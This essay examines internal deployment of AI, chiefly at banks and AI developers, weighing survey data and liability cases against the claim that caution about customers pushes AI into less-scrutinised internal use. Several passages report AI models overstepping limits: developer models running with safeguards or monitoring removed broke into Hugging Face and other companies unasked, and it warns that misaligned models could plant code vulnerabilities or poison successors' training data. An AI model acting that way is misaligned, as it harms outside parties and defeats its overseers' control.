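# Internal Deployment of AI Where Public Scrutiny Is Weakest

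## What is internal deployment, and why do outsiders see so little of it?

Internal deployment means using an AI system for work only within the organisation that runs it, whether that organisation built the system or bought it. A bank does this when it gives its staff an assistant that searches the policy manuals. An AI developer, meaning a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general-purpose models, does it when it uses one of its models to write code for the next. In customer-facing use, by contrast, customers or the public deal with the system directly, as with a chatbot on a bank's website. During development, which comes before both, people are still building and testing the system and nobody relies on it for work yet.

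Researchers who study AI developers usually define the term more narrowly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same words. Taken literally, this definition excludes a bank that licenses its model from another company, although *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that firms can also use off-the-shelf AI internally. The definition would also miss a model that a developer uses for its most sensitive work but also sells to the public, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) points out. That paper instead counts a model if the developer uses it for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure.

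Much of this difficulty goes away if one distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model plus the instructions, data and permissions around it. Anyone can rent the model, but only the bank's staff can use the system that connects it to the bank's records, so it is the system that is internally deployed.

The term still covers a wide range of cases. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that a system may stay inside a company permanently or only for a while (OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it). It may serve the legal department or the research staff, and it may independently handle anything from small, self-contained jobs to large parts of the company's workflow. The border with development is also less firm than the definitions suggest. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that its models, running with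 reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which nobody had asked them to target. This was misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer and users did not intend. The models affected an outside company even though they were still being tested and had not yet been put to work.

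### Three kinds of internal use

The simplest kind is a tool that helps staff. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal policy for Congress, describes a regional financial institution that was piloting a chatbot to answer employees' questions about policies and procedures. The employee reads the answer and decides what to do with it.

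A back-office decision is a decision about customers or markets made by a system that the people affected never see. Credit scoring is a common example. A bank's model uses an applicant's credit report and transaction history to predict whether they will repay. The applicant hears the decision from the bank and never interacts with the model.

Internal deployment also includes AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools with some independence. *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives an example from the bank BNY. A fund manager in Hong Kong emails at two in the morning, New York time, about a transfer that has not settled. An agent can read the email, pull the records and draft a reply, which a human manager at the bank reviews before it goes out. This counts as internal because the client is still dealing with the manager, even though the agent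 may have written the words. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that BNY gives such agents their own logins and nicknames, and that agents at UBS can carry out trades and money transfers once an adviser has approved the transaction.

Real products can fit more than one category. *Scotiabank launches agentic AI tool to give bankers more client time* (Kervin, 2026) reports that Scotiabank has given its bankers two agents. The bank says they do an hour's financial analysis in less than a minute and make credit reviews up to 30% faster. The agents are described as staff tools, but a credit review can affect what happens to a borrower, and how much of the judgment remains with the banker depends on how closely the banker reads the agent's output.

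An organization handles its internal systems itself, but their errors can harm people outside it. Wells Fargo used an internal underwriting tool to work out which struggling homeowners qualified for easier mortgage terms. The tool was ordinary software, not a modern AI model, and an arithmetic error made it overestimate attorneys' fees. Fortune (2018) reported that the bank wrongly turned down 870 customers over about eight years, and some 545 of them lost their homes.

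### How faults come to light

When a public chatbot gives bad advice, many people can notice. Users complain, journalists test it and publish the results, researchers run thousands of test questions, and competitors look for weaknesses to advertise. Someone may sue, or a regulator may investigate. Few of them need the company's permission. Kwon and Casper give a similar list for public systems and argue that internal deployment "generates no such signals", because information comes out only when the company chooses to release it.

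That seems right for staff tools but a little too strong for back-office decisions. A borrower can complain about a refusal but cannot see the software error behind it, so outsiders see 870 wrong refusals over eight years as unrelated cases. Employees may see the pattern, but their complaints stay inside the firm unless somebody leaks them.

Journalists depend on those leaks or on what the firm publishes. The Wells Fargo numbers came from the bank's own securities filings. WFAE, the public radio station in Charlotte, reported that the bank corrected a first error in October 2015 and gave its original estimate of 625 customers and 400 foreclosures nearly three years later, in August 2018. An expanded internal review then found a related error that had run until April 2018, which raised the totals to 870 customers and 545 foreclosures.

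Researchers and competitors can rarely examine an internal system because they can't log in to it. Researchers can sometimes work backwards from outcomes if someone publishes them in bulk, but that is a slow way to find a fault in a fee calculation. Lawsuits can expose internal systems, because a court can force a company to hand over documents that no journalist could get. But the claimant has to suspect something first, and usually has to have been harmed already. Unlike these other outsiders, some regulators have the power to enter a company and ask about its systems.

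Outsiders can also learn of a fault when its effects spread beyond the company. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face could see the attack, but the public learned its source from OpenAI. The refused homeowners, similarly, could see the effect but not its cause. Some faults have no visible effect outside the company, such as a bad analysis that misleads a bank's managers or a flaw in the code a developer uses for training. Stix and colleagues expect that companies will tend to discover problems in internal systems only after something fails, while staff build more and more of their work on those systems.

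### Fewer safeguards, deeper access, higher stakes

Kwon and Casper argue that internal AI systems differ from public ones in three respects, which would make the low visibility of internal systems a greater concern. Their paper is about AI developers, so each point may not fully apply to a bank.

Models used inside the company may have weaker safeguards than the versions customers get. A developer that sells a model trains it to refuse harmful requests, filters its output and restricts what customers may do with it. Inside the company, the developer can accept more risk because the users are known employees and safeguards reduce performance. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request. Stix and colleagues (2025) called their account of weaker internal safeguards speculative because they lacked outside evidence. Developers have since provided some.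 *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring it applies to public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. These statements are good evidence that developers do run models this way, but weaker evidence about everyday use, because both concern tests and OpenAI's reason was to measure the full extent of the cyber risk. The point applies less to banks, since a bank that rents a commercial model presumably gets the vendor's refusal training with it.

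The comparison works much better for access. A customer reaches a model through an interface that meters, logs and limits each request. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions, change its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other tools, so a careless or malicious employee can direct it to do something harmful. The system itself can also do more. Kwon and Casper mention reading private code, changing experimental code, launching training runs and calling on other AI systems in a chain that gets little human attention. A bank's AI agent with its own login has a more limited form of the same access.

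Finally, internal systems can be given different tasks. Customers get a product with little access to the company's sensitive data. Inside, a company can let a system study detailed records of user behaviour, plan strategy from confidential information or help design the next model. Kwon and Casper describe this internal work as upstream of whatever the company later sells, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the training data of its successors. Not every internal use is high-stakes. A chatbot that answers staff questions about the expenses policy is less dangerous than a public tool that gives investment advice. The comparison is best read as describing what internal deployment permits, and for a bank the stakes depend mainly on whether the system influences decisions about customers.

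### Hidden from the public, open to an examiner

So far, "oversight" has meant both public scrutiny and supervision, but a system can have either one without the other. Public scrutiny is what customers, journalists, researchers and competitors can find out for themselves. Supervision is inspection by officials with the legal power to see inside the firm.

GAO found that US financial regulators oversee AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and risk-based examinations. A bank examiner can ask about a credit model that no customer will see. Banks also list, test, approve and monitor the models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. Examiners generally keep their findings confidential, so they can get a fault corrected without the public hearing of it. Supervisors can also miss faults. Wells Fargo was under federal supervision for all eight years in which its tool miscounted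 attorneys' fees.

AI developers' released models get enormous public scrutiny, while their internal deployments face what Charnock and colleagues call "limited external oversight". The law has begun to change, and California now requires the largest developers to write and submit quarterly summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Kwon and Casper find gaps in the newer AI laws on this point and compare oversight of AI developers with that of nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives.

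### The displacement claim

Several recent writers want more control over what happens inside AI companies. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, goes further and argues that developers should be allowed to use only released models for their internal research, because the lag between their internal and public models is bad for transparency. Neither position depends on why the AI is internal.

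The displacement claim holds that caution about customer-facing uses moves AI into internal operations that are less closely overseen. For example, a firm afraid of an embarrassing chatbot would use the same technology where mistakes would not cause embarrassment. The claim sounds plausible, but it combines three statements that could each be false.

One claim is that firms use AI internally before they use it with customers. Dates and adoption figures can settle this, provided they are compared for the same kind of AI. Credit scoring models and staff chatbots have very different histories, which an average across all "AI" would hide.

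Another question is whether caution about customers is the cause. Even if internal use does come first, firms may have other reasons for it, such as larger savings. Stix and colleagues list two for AI developers: automating their scarcest and most expensive labour, and keeping competitors from learning about their progress. Some caution would also slow internal use. Financial institutions told GAO that they were slower to adopt AI where reliability or explainability matters most, or where they were unsure how regulations would apply. Those concerns would hold back an internal credit model just as much as a public chatbot. The test is whether a firm would have put the system to the same internal use even if it had no worries about customers.

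The remaining claim is that internal systems get weaker oversight. Whether this is true depends on who is doing the overseeing. The public nearly always sees less of an internal system, but whether supervisors also see less, and whether the firm itself checks less carefully, varies with the industry and the kind of use.

One of these statements can be true while the other is false, and that changes the remedy. If firms start with internal deployment because the savings are there, then making customer-facing AI easier to launch would make very little more of their AI use visible to outsiders. Weak oversight of internal systems would still be a problem that somebody would have to fix directly.

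## Do financial firms use AI internally before they use it with customers?

The most detailed recent evidence comes from a British survey run by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. The regulators published its fourth edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies sent in 196 responses, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of all respondents were using AI and that generative AI, which produces text or code, accounted for 56% of the systems they listed. Operations and IT had the most systems of any business area, at about 31%.

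That 31% is a poor measure of internal use because it is based on which department runs a system, which is weak evidence of who deals with it. Much of the other 69% could be internal too, since an insurer's claims department can run a model that no policyholder ever sees. The answers about agents are more useful because the regulators asked what the agents were for.

### Many agents for staff, few for customers

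Of the 105 firms, 80% (about 84) had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. The most common kinds were coding agents and agents for general office productivity. Only 16% (about 17 firms) used agents for automated communications with customers. Including firms that planned to raises that figure to 34% (about 36 firms), which is still fewer than half the number that already had agents.

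Firms also described how much their agents may do. While 80% had agents that support a person's decision, 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval only for certain actions. Just 2%, which in a sample of 105 means two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. (A firm can appear at several of these levels, because it can run several agents.)

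Internal agents are common, but firms limit what they can do. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting their plans for the coming year. Banks are careful about using AI to trade, even though they can do so without any customer dealing with the AI. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater all bar AI from making trading decisions alone, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

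Other surveys give very different figures for autonomy. The trade publication CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. The results may differ because of how autonomy is defined. At least 46% of the British firms use autonomous agents if the term includes agents that can act within predefined rules, but only 2% do if it is limited to agents that work with almost no supervision.

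### What changed since 2024

The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), drew 118 responses, 50 of them from UK banks. 75% of firms were then using AI. Operations and IT had about 22% of the use cases, twice the share of retail banking, the next largest area. The two editions suggest that AI has spread and shifted further towards internal operations, but the regulators warn that changes in the mix of respondents and the survey's scope limit direct comparison. The rise from 22% to 31% may be partly due to different firms answering.

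The autonomy figures are even easier to misread, because both editions give a figure of 2%, but for different things. The 2024 figure is the share of *use cases*, across every kind of AI, that made decisions with full autonomy. The 2026 figure is the share of *firms* with at least one broadly autonomous agent, so a firm with hundreds of such agents counts the same as a firm with one.

In the 2024 survey, the most common use of AI was optimising internal processes (41% of firms), followed by cybersecurity (37%) and fraud detection (33%). The newest technology, foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind today's assistants and agents), was more concentrated in internal functions than AI as a whole. Operations and IT had about 30% of foundation model uses, compared with 22% of all AI uses. Foundation models made up 17% of use cases overall, but 29% in legal departments and 28%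 in human resources, which customers rarely deal with.

Firms expected this to change over the next three years. An additional 36% said they would use AI for customer support, including chatbots, which was the largest increase for any use the Bank reported. The 2026 figure of 16% doesn't show whether they are on track, because it covers only agents, not simpler chatbots.

### Customer support is close behind

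The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial companies worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 203 were fintechs, meaning companies built around financial technology, and 149 were traditional institutions. Firms reported how far they had got with each of 28 uses of AI. Four of the five most common uses were back-office functions, and the other was customer support.

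| Use of AI | Fully deployed | Pilot or in development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process automation | 32% | 47% | 79% |
| Data visualisation | 34% | 41% | 75% |
| Software development | 42% | 33% | 75% |
| Customer support | 27% | 46% | 73% |
| Data and knowledge management | 30% | 39% | 69% |

The summary of the Cambridge report gives 74% for customer support, presumably because of rounding. Either way, customer support is almost level with software development and ahead of data and knowledge management. If firms generally used AI only internally until they trusted it, the gap between internal and customer-facing uses would probably be wider.

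Some of the gap between internal and customer-facing uses reappears when only finished deployments are counted. Software development is well ahead of customer support, at 42% against 27%, but the other internal uses are at 30% to 34%, a small lead for a survey of this size. Process automation was also more often in pilot or development than fully deployed, and since it is an internal use, wariness of public exposure is unlikely to explain that.

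The answer depends on the kind of firm. Among traditional institutions, 78% used AI for process automation and 67% for customer support. Among fintechs, both figures were 82%. The overall average therefore combines a clear lead for internal use at traditional institutions with no lead at fintechs. The lack of a gap at fintechs is perhaps unsurprising, since they may deal with their customers only through an app. The balance between fintechs and banks in a sample can therefore decide the result, and the Cambridge sample has more fintechs. It also has many small firms, with 37% of respondents employing no more than about 50 people.

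"Customer support" is also a loose category that could cover a chatbot that answers customers directly or a tool that drafts replies for an employee to check and send. A drafting tool, such as BNY's email agents, is an internal deployment. The two are not separated in the Cambridge numbers, so 74% is best taken as an upper limit on the share of firms whose customers use support AI directly.

### Which came first at the large banks

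A one-time survey can show that firms use AI more internally than with customers, but not which use came first. Establishing the order requires counts from several dates. Evident, a company that benchmarks banks' use of AI, has published a series of such counts, based on announcements by 50 of the world's largest banks.

The earliest count covered 74 AI uses that the banks made public between March and July 2024. According to Finadium's *Evident*, the banks were mainly choosing tools for employees, and help for software developers was prominent among the generative AI uses. Evident counted again for the first half of 2025 and identified the end users. CIO Dive reports that customers could directly use only 15 of 97 generative AI uses. The other 82, about 85%, were for staff or reached customers through staff.

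Ten leading banks, including JPMorgan, Citigroup and Bank of America, had given internal AI tools to more than 800,000 employees, or two-thirds of their combined workforce. Evident has since described banks giving thousands of developers AI agents to write and maintain software, with average productivity gains of 10–20%. BNY's email-answering agents and Scotiabank's credit-review agents are part of the same trend.

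By 2026 the balance between internal and customer-facing uses had begun to shift. Evident's *AI Use Case Trends in Banking* (2026) counted 93 new uses in the second quarter, 45% more than in the previous quarter and the most it had recorded. Generative AI uses nearly doubled, and customer engagement led the increase. Customers do not necessarily use these "engagement" tools themselves, since employees may operate them. Much of the growth in commercial banking and wealth management came from work customers do not see, such as automated identity checks at BNP Paribas and end-to-end credit automation at Danske Bank. Six banks announced their first use of agents, but Evident judged that the technology was growing more in the number of banks using it than in the difficulty of its tasks.

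Banks' own accounts fit a pattern of using AI internally before using it with customers. In December 2025 NatWest, Lloyds and Starling said they were preparing trials of agents with retail customers. Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* called this a major shift, since banks had until then used agents in the back office. NatWest was testing agents that investigate and analyse complaints. Starling planned a tool that would set up a customer's standing orders and spending trackers on request. JPMorgan was using agents for back-office work and would not discuss plans for customers.

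Lloyds is the clearest example of a bank starting with internal use, but it is also the example that least supports the displacement claim. It had announced a pilot, run with its own employees, of a tool meant to help customers manage their money, so the bank was testing a customer product. Some of what looks like internal use is this kind of testing, which prepares a product for customers. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, expected early consumer applications to arrive "in earnest" at the start of 2026. Ten months later they had arrived at a minority of firms, with 16% of those in the British survey using agents to communicate with customers.

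Counts of announcements depend on what banks choose to announce. Finadium reported in 2025 that four banks, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, CommBank and ANZ, accounted for 35% of the 167 uses Evident had documented by then. Internal uses are probably undercounted more than external ones, because a bank can hardly hide a chatbot from the customers who are supposed to use it but can run an internal tool for years without mentioning it. If so, Evident's figures understate the share of the banks' AI that is internal.

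### Older AI was on both sides already

Most of this evidence concerns generative AI and agents, which banks have used for only a few years. Financial firms used other kinds of AI long before that, and it is much harder to establish whether they used those internally before they used them with customers.

*Beware the gap* (2024), a report by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, examined 624 uses of AI that 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms had in operation or in development in December 2023, just before the current wave of AI. Most uses were internal-facing. Where AI dealt with consumers directly, it generally worked within set limits, as with chatbots that gave pre-written answers to simple questions. Most uses relied on long-established techniques, and generative AI made up only 5% of those in operation but 22% of those in development.

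ASIC counted only uses of AI that affected consumers directly or indirectly, so even the uses its report calls "internal-facing" had some effect on them. A full inventory would presumably have shown an even higher share of internal uses. Firms used models in back-office decisions to predict whether a borrower would default, sort insurance claims and flag transactions as possible fraud. Some also predicted which customers were likely to leave, so as to target them with offers, or used AI to help decide who should get a discount.

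It makes little sense to ask whether systems like these were used internally before they were used with customers. A model that predicts loan defaults is internal because of the job it does. Banks do not later use it to talk to borrowers, and it would stay internal even at a bank with no worries about chatbots.

Customers had already been dealing with older AI for some time. According to Finadium's account of the 2024 count, firms still relied on traditional AI, which analyses and predicts, for customer experience as well as fraud detection. In 2025, Wells Fargo added Google's Gemini model to Fargo, a virtual assistant that customers already used. Counting only generative AI therefore makes a bank like Wells Fargo look more focused on internal uses than it was.

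### What the counts leave out

Every survey here counts firms or uses, so a model that screens every insurance claim counts the same as a tool that tidies up meeting notes. The 2024 British survey partly corrects for this by asking firms to rate the materiality of their uses, meaning how much harm a system could do to their finances, decisions or customers. Firms rated 62% of their uses low, 22% medium and 16% high. Low and medium ratings were most common in operations and IT, the department with the most AI, while high ratings were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking.

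Another problem with the ratings is that firms assign them with their own interests in mind. The Bank of England's definition covers the number of customers a model applies to, but also the firm's solvency and financial performance. By those financial measures, Wells Fargo's faulty underwriting tool would have seemed minor, even though hundreds of the borrowers it wrongly refused lost their homes. ASIC saw the same thinking in Australia, where some firms considered the risks of AI to the business and overlooked the harm to consumers.

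The sources also define "internal" differently. Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and an employee reads the score. The Bank of England would probably classify the model under retail banking, because it sorts uses by business area. The Cambridge researchers put credit models under risk and compliance, which they keep separate from both the front and the back office. Evident, which counts by end user, would treat it as an employee tool. ASIC would call it internal-facing but still include it because it affects consumers. Counting such models as internal makes banks' AI use look more internal than leaving them out does, so percentages from different surveys should not be averaged or ranked against one another.

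The British survey was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). The Cambridge survey was also voluntary, and its researchers warn that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. That probably inflates the share of firms using AI, but it is less clear that it would distort the balance between internal and customer-facing uses.

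### How far the first part of the claim holds

Established banks do seem to have used generative AI and agents internally before using them with customers, and internal use is still more common. Evident's successive counts show the order, and the British figures on agents show that the imbalance remained in late 2026 across a wider range of firms. But the lead was short. Commerzbank launched an AI avatar for customers in April 2025, nine months after the end of the period in which Evident found banks concentrating on staff tools.

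The Cambridge data show no such lead for internal use at fintechs, and finding out whether there ever was one would require dated records from individual firms. The pattern also can't be generalized to all AI, because much of the AI that affects customers most consists of models that predict loan defaults and tools that screen claims, which were never meant to become customer-facing.

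## Is caution about customers the cause?

Banks and insurers have been wary of putting generative AI in front of customers. In *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) used desk research and conversations with firms to review the industry's uses of AI. They wrote it for the Financial Stability Institute, a part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that works on financial supervision. They found that firms were experimenting with generative AI to make staff more productive, but that its use in customer-facing services and high-risk activities was "relatively limited". They suggested three reasons: concern about customer acceptance and the effect on customers, overreliance on the outside companies that supply the models, and uncertainty about regulation.

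Caution about customers would explain why they saw little generative AI. For the displacement claim to hold, firms must also have put extra AI into their internal operations as a result, and Crisanto and colleagues don't argue that. They say only that the pattern "seems to reflect" caution, since this is their reading of the industry and not something they measured.

Only one of the three reasons is specifically about customers. A bank depends on its vendor just as much when it rents a model for its staff, and worry about vendors has not stopped firms from buying. DIGIT reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' systems in depth. Regulatory uncertainty is only partly about customers, because it also holds back internal systems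 such as credit models. Crisanto and colleagues cite the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, as reporting that some banks had become cautious, particularly about uses that affect consumers, because they were unsure what regulators expected on fairness, privacy and explainability.

Still, the history of chatbots is good evidence that firms really were cautious about customers. Crisanto and colleagues cite an official estimate that 37% of the US population interacted with a bank's chatbot in 2022. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, had recorded 1.5 billion interactions in the five years to June 2023. Banks already had the channel, the customers and a good idea of the savings, yet they were slow to use generative AI in these chatbots. Older chatbots gave pre-written answers, but a generative one can produce an answer that nobody has approved. Firms that were comfortable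 with the older kind were presumably hesitant because they worried about what a generative chatbot might tell people.

Customers have given firms some reason to hesitate. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, reports that one in five UK adults were open to AI making financial decisions for them, and about 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice.

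### What a mistake in front of a customer costs

The Consumer Duty legally requires British firms to deliver good outcomes for their retail customers. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that this includes acting in good faith and avoiding foreseeable harm. The duty's requirements for a particular AI system are less clear. The industry body TheCityUK told the FCA that its members wanted clarity on this, especially where unregulated technology companies supply part of the system. A bank that launches a chatbot therefore takes on a cost it can't easily estimate.

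But the duty is about outcomes, so it still applies when a bank's employees use the AI and its customers never see it. Mills counts affordability checks and complaints handling among the tasks where models affect outcomes for consumers. The duty therefore gives a bank little reason to prefer a hidden credit model to a visible chatbot, though the bank may still prefer it because customers can take screenshots of what a chatbot tells them.

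In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website gave the actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot.

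Rivers (2024), who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, rejected that argument. Rivers wrote that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Rivers also found that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded C$812.02, including interest and fees.

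The sum is trivial, and a small-claims ruling about an airline does not bind courts that hear cases against banks. A bank's lawyers would worry more that Rivers needed no special law on AI. Under the existing law of negligent misrepresentation, which Rivers applied, a seller that carelessly misleads a customer owes damages if the customer reasonably relies on the information and loses money. A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people. Rivers's reasoning would probably also make a firm liable if an employee read the wrong rule off an internal tool and repeated it to a customer over the phone. Restricting a tool to employees reduces this kind of liability only if they catch its errors.

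Companies have also had to publicly reverse course after automating customer service. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. 字母榜's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026) reports that this was about two-thirds of its customer service chats, or the work of 700 full-time staff, and that Klarna expected a $40 million improvement in profit that year. In 2025 it began recruiting human agents again. Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, reports that its chief executive admitted the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs.

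Commonwealth Bank of Australia had a similar embarrassment on a smaller scale. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs as it introduced an AI voice bot. Information Age reports that the bank reversed the decision the following month after weeks of pressure from staff and their union. In a statement to HRD, quoted in *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank apologised to the employees and said it "should have been more thorough" in assessing the roles.

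These stories would make any manager hesitate over a customer-facing launch, but they are much weaker evidence of displacement. Klarna responded by hiring people and Commonwealth Bank by keeping them, and none of these accounts describes either company moving the technology into its back office. Internal projects also fail. Bussewitz reports that Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations. She also quotes a consultant saying that companies don't always announce such reversals. If internal failures are easier to keep quiet, managers who learn from the news will overestimate how much riskier customer-facing projects are.

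### Other reasons to start inside

Firms would have had many reasons to use AI internally even if no customer had complained. BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises a report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The Board attributed the growth of AI in finance to better models, more data and more computing power, and to firms' wish to cut costs and keep up with competitors. It judged the technical advances to be the larger influence at the time.

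Coding tools are the easiest case to judge, and caution about customers explains almost none of their use. They are a large part of internal AI, and coding agents are among the most common agents at British financial firms. A retail bank has no customer-facing coding work for these tools, and it would have wanted them even if chatbots carried no legal risk.

One explanation for the other internal uses is that they save money sooner than customer-facing ones. JPMorgan expected AI to help it process 230,000 customer-identity files in 2025, up from 155,000 in 2022, with 20% fewer staff, according to figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite. That is about 85% more files per employee. If savings decide which uses firms adopt first, firms should report gains from internal work more often, and they do, though not by much. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 79% of firms reported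 productivity gains in technology, data and product teams, 75% in the back office and 69% in the front office, where staff deal with clients. These are firms' own impressions, and Klarna's forecast of $40 million suggests that firms can expect large savings from customer service too.

A related explanation, that internal tasks are easier to measure, seems doubtful. Call centres are among the most closely measured workplaces, and Klarna could count its assistant's conversations within a month. The value of a tool that helps a lawyer draft contracts is much harder to measure. The Cambridge researchers found that 55% of firms, and 76% of those with more than 5,000 employees, had difficulty measuring the value of AI. They did not separate internal from customer-facing uses, so their figures don't show which is harder to measure.

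Staff can also correct errors before they do damage. This explanation is better supported, partly because it accounts for firms' hesitation over internal uses where a mistake would be hard to undo, which caution about customers does not. British firms rarely plan to let agents make payments or execute trades, though neither involves talking to a customer. The Cambridge researchers found AI concentrated in functions where "the risk of error is bounded". Mills similarly expects firms to automate routine, reversible work from end to end, and to keep human approval for matters such as disputed transactions.

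Human resources is another example. In the Cambridge survey, 71% of firms with mature AI programmes used AI there, compared with 36% of less mature firms, the widest gap for any use. The researchers point to worries about bias, the difficulty of connecting AI to old systems, and EU law, which classes this use as high-risk. These concerns have little to do with bank customers. Firms seem to avoid mistakes they can't reverse, and a false statement to a customer is only one of these.

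Finally, trying a tool on staff first is ordinary prudence. Crisanto and colleagues cite an industry study in which firms expected to introduce generative AI gradually, to limit harm to outsiders while the technology matured. If this is the reason, some internal tools should eventually be offered to customers. Lloyds' employee pilot of a money-management tool was meant to lead to a customer version. PwC lists customer-facing uses that firms were testing with the FCA in December 2025, including help with complaints, savings decisions and debt. In these cases caution about customers does cause internal use, but only while the trial lasts. The prediction fails for coding tools and credit models, which have no customer-facing form.

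### Holding back is not the same as moving inward

An example with invented numbers shows why these explanations are easy to confuse. A bank is considering a customer chatbot worth 10 million a year and an internal agent worth 6 million, before subtracting what it expects to pay for their mistakes. Then a court ruling doubles the chatbot's expected liability.

| Invented figures, in millions a year | Chatbot | Internal agent |
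|---|---|---|
| Value before liability | 10 | 6 |
| Expected liability before the ruling | 3 | 1 |
| Net value before the ruling | 7 | 5 |
| Expected liability after the ruling | 6 | 1 |
| Net value after the ruling | 4 | 5 |

If the bank has only one team of engineers and can build only one system, the ruling leads it to build the agent instead of the chatbot. This is displacement in the full sense, because the bank would not have built the agent without the ruling.

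If the bank can build both systems, the ruling does not shift any of its AI to internal use. Both are still worth building, so the bank is 3 million worse off but runs the same AI in the same places. If the liability rises further, to 11 million, the bank drops the chatbot. Internal systems then go from half of its AI to all of it, although the bank has not added any. A survey of this bank would show a large shift towards internal use, but it would be wrong to call that displacement.

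So the claim depends on whether customer-facing and internal projects compete for the same people and money. To some extent they must. Firms in the Cambridge survey named a shortage of AI talent more often than any other obstacle (41%), and 29% named a lack of money and other resources. Just over half spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, and a firm with that budget may well have to choose between the two kinds of project. A large bank is in a different position. The Singaporean bank DBS had deployed more than 800 AI models across 350 uses, according to Crisanto and colleagues, so cancelling one chatbot would not free up the resources for its whole internal programme. It might free up a team for the next project, which could also be customer-facing.

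Displacement would matter because it can increase expected harm, as the example also shows. Expected harm here is the chance that the system fails, times the loss per day, times the number of days until somebody discovers the fault. Suppose the chatbot has a 10% chance of failing and loses 0.1 million a day when it does. If customers expose the fault in 5 days, the expected harm is 0.05 million. The agent is half as likely to fail and loses the same amount per day, but nobody notices for 60 days, so its expected harm is 0.3 million, six times as much. In the one-team bank, the ruling has led managers to replace a system with a riskier one. Their choice makes financial sense to them because they expect to pay less in liability for the agent.

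The result depends on the assumed discovery times, which real cases do not always match. It was 89 days after Moffatt saw the chatbot's answer, and three days after Air Canada received the screenshot, that the airline admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words". With the invented figures, a chatbot fault that lasts more than 30 days does more expected harm than the agent. Internal faults vary just as widely in how long they last. A coding agent's mistake may cause a test to fail within minutes, while the error in Wells Fargo's underwriting tool lasted about eight years.

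### What the evidence can test

If caution about customers displaces AI into internal work, firms that hold back more with customers should, other things being equal, use more AI internally. The Cambridge survey allows a rough check, and it shows the opposite pattern. Fintechs are much more willing than traditional institutions to use AI in customer support, but they also use it slightly more for process automation, and 84% use it for software development, compared with 72% of traditional institutions.

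This counts against a strong version of the claim but does not refute it. Fintechs are keener on AI in general, which could raise both figures and hide a real trade-off. A fair test would compare firms that are equally keen on AI and differ only in how much they fear a public mistake.

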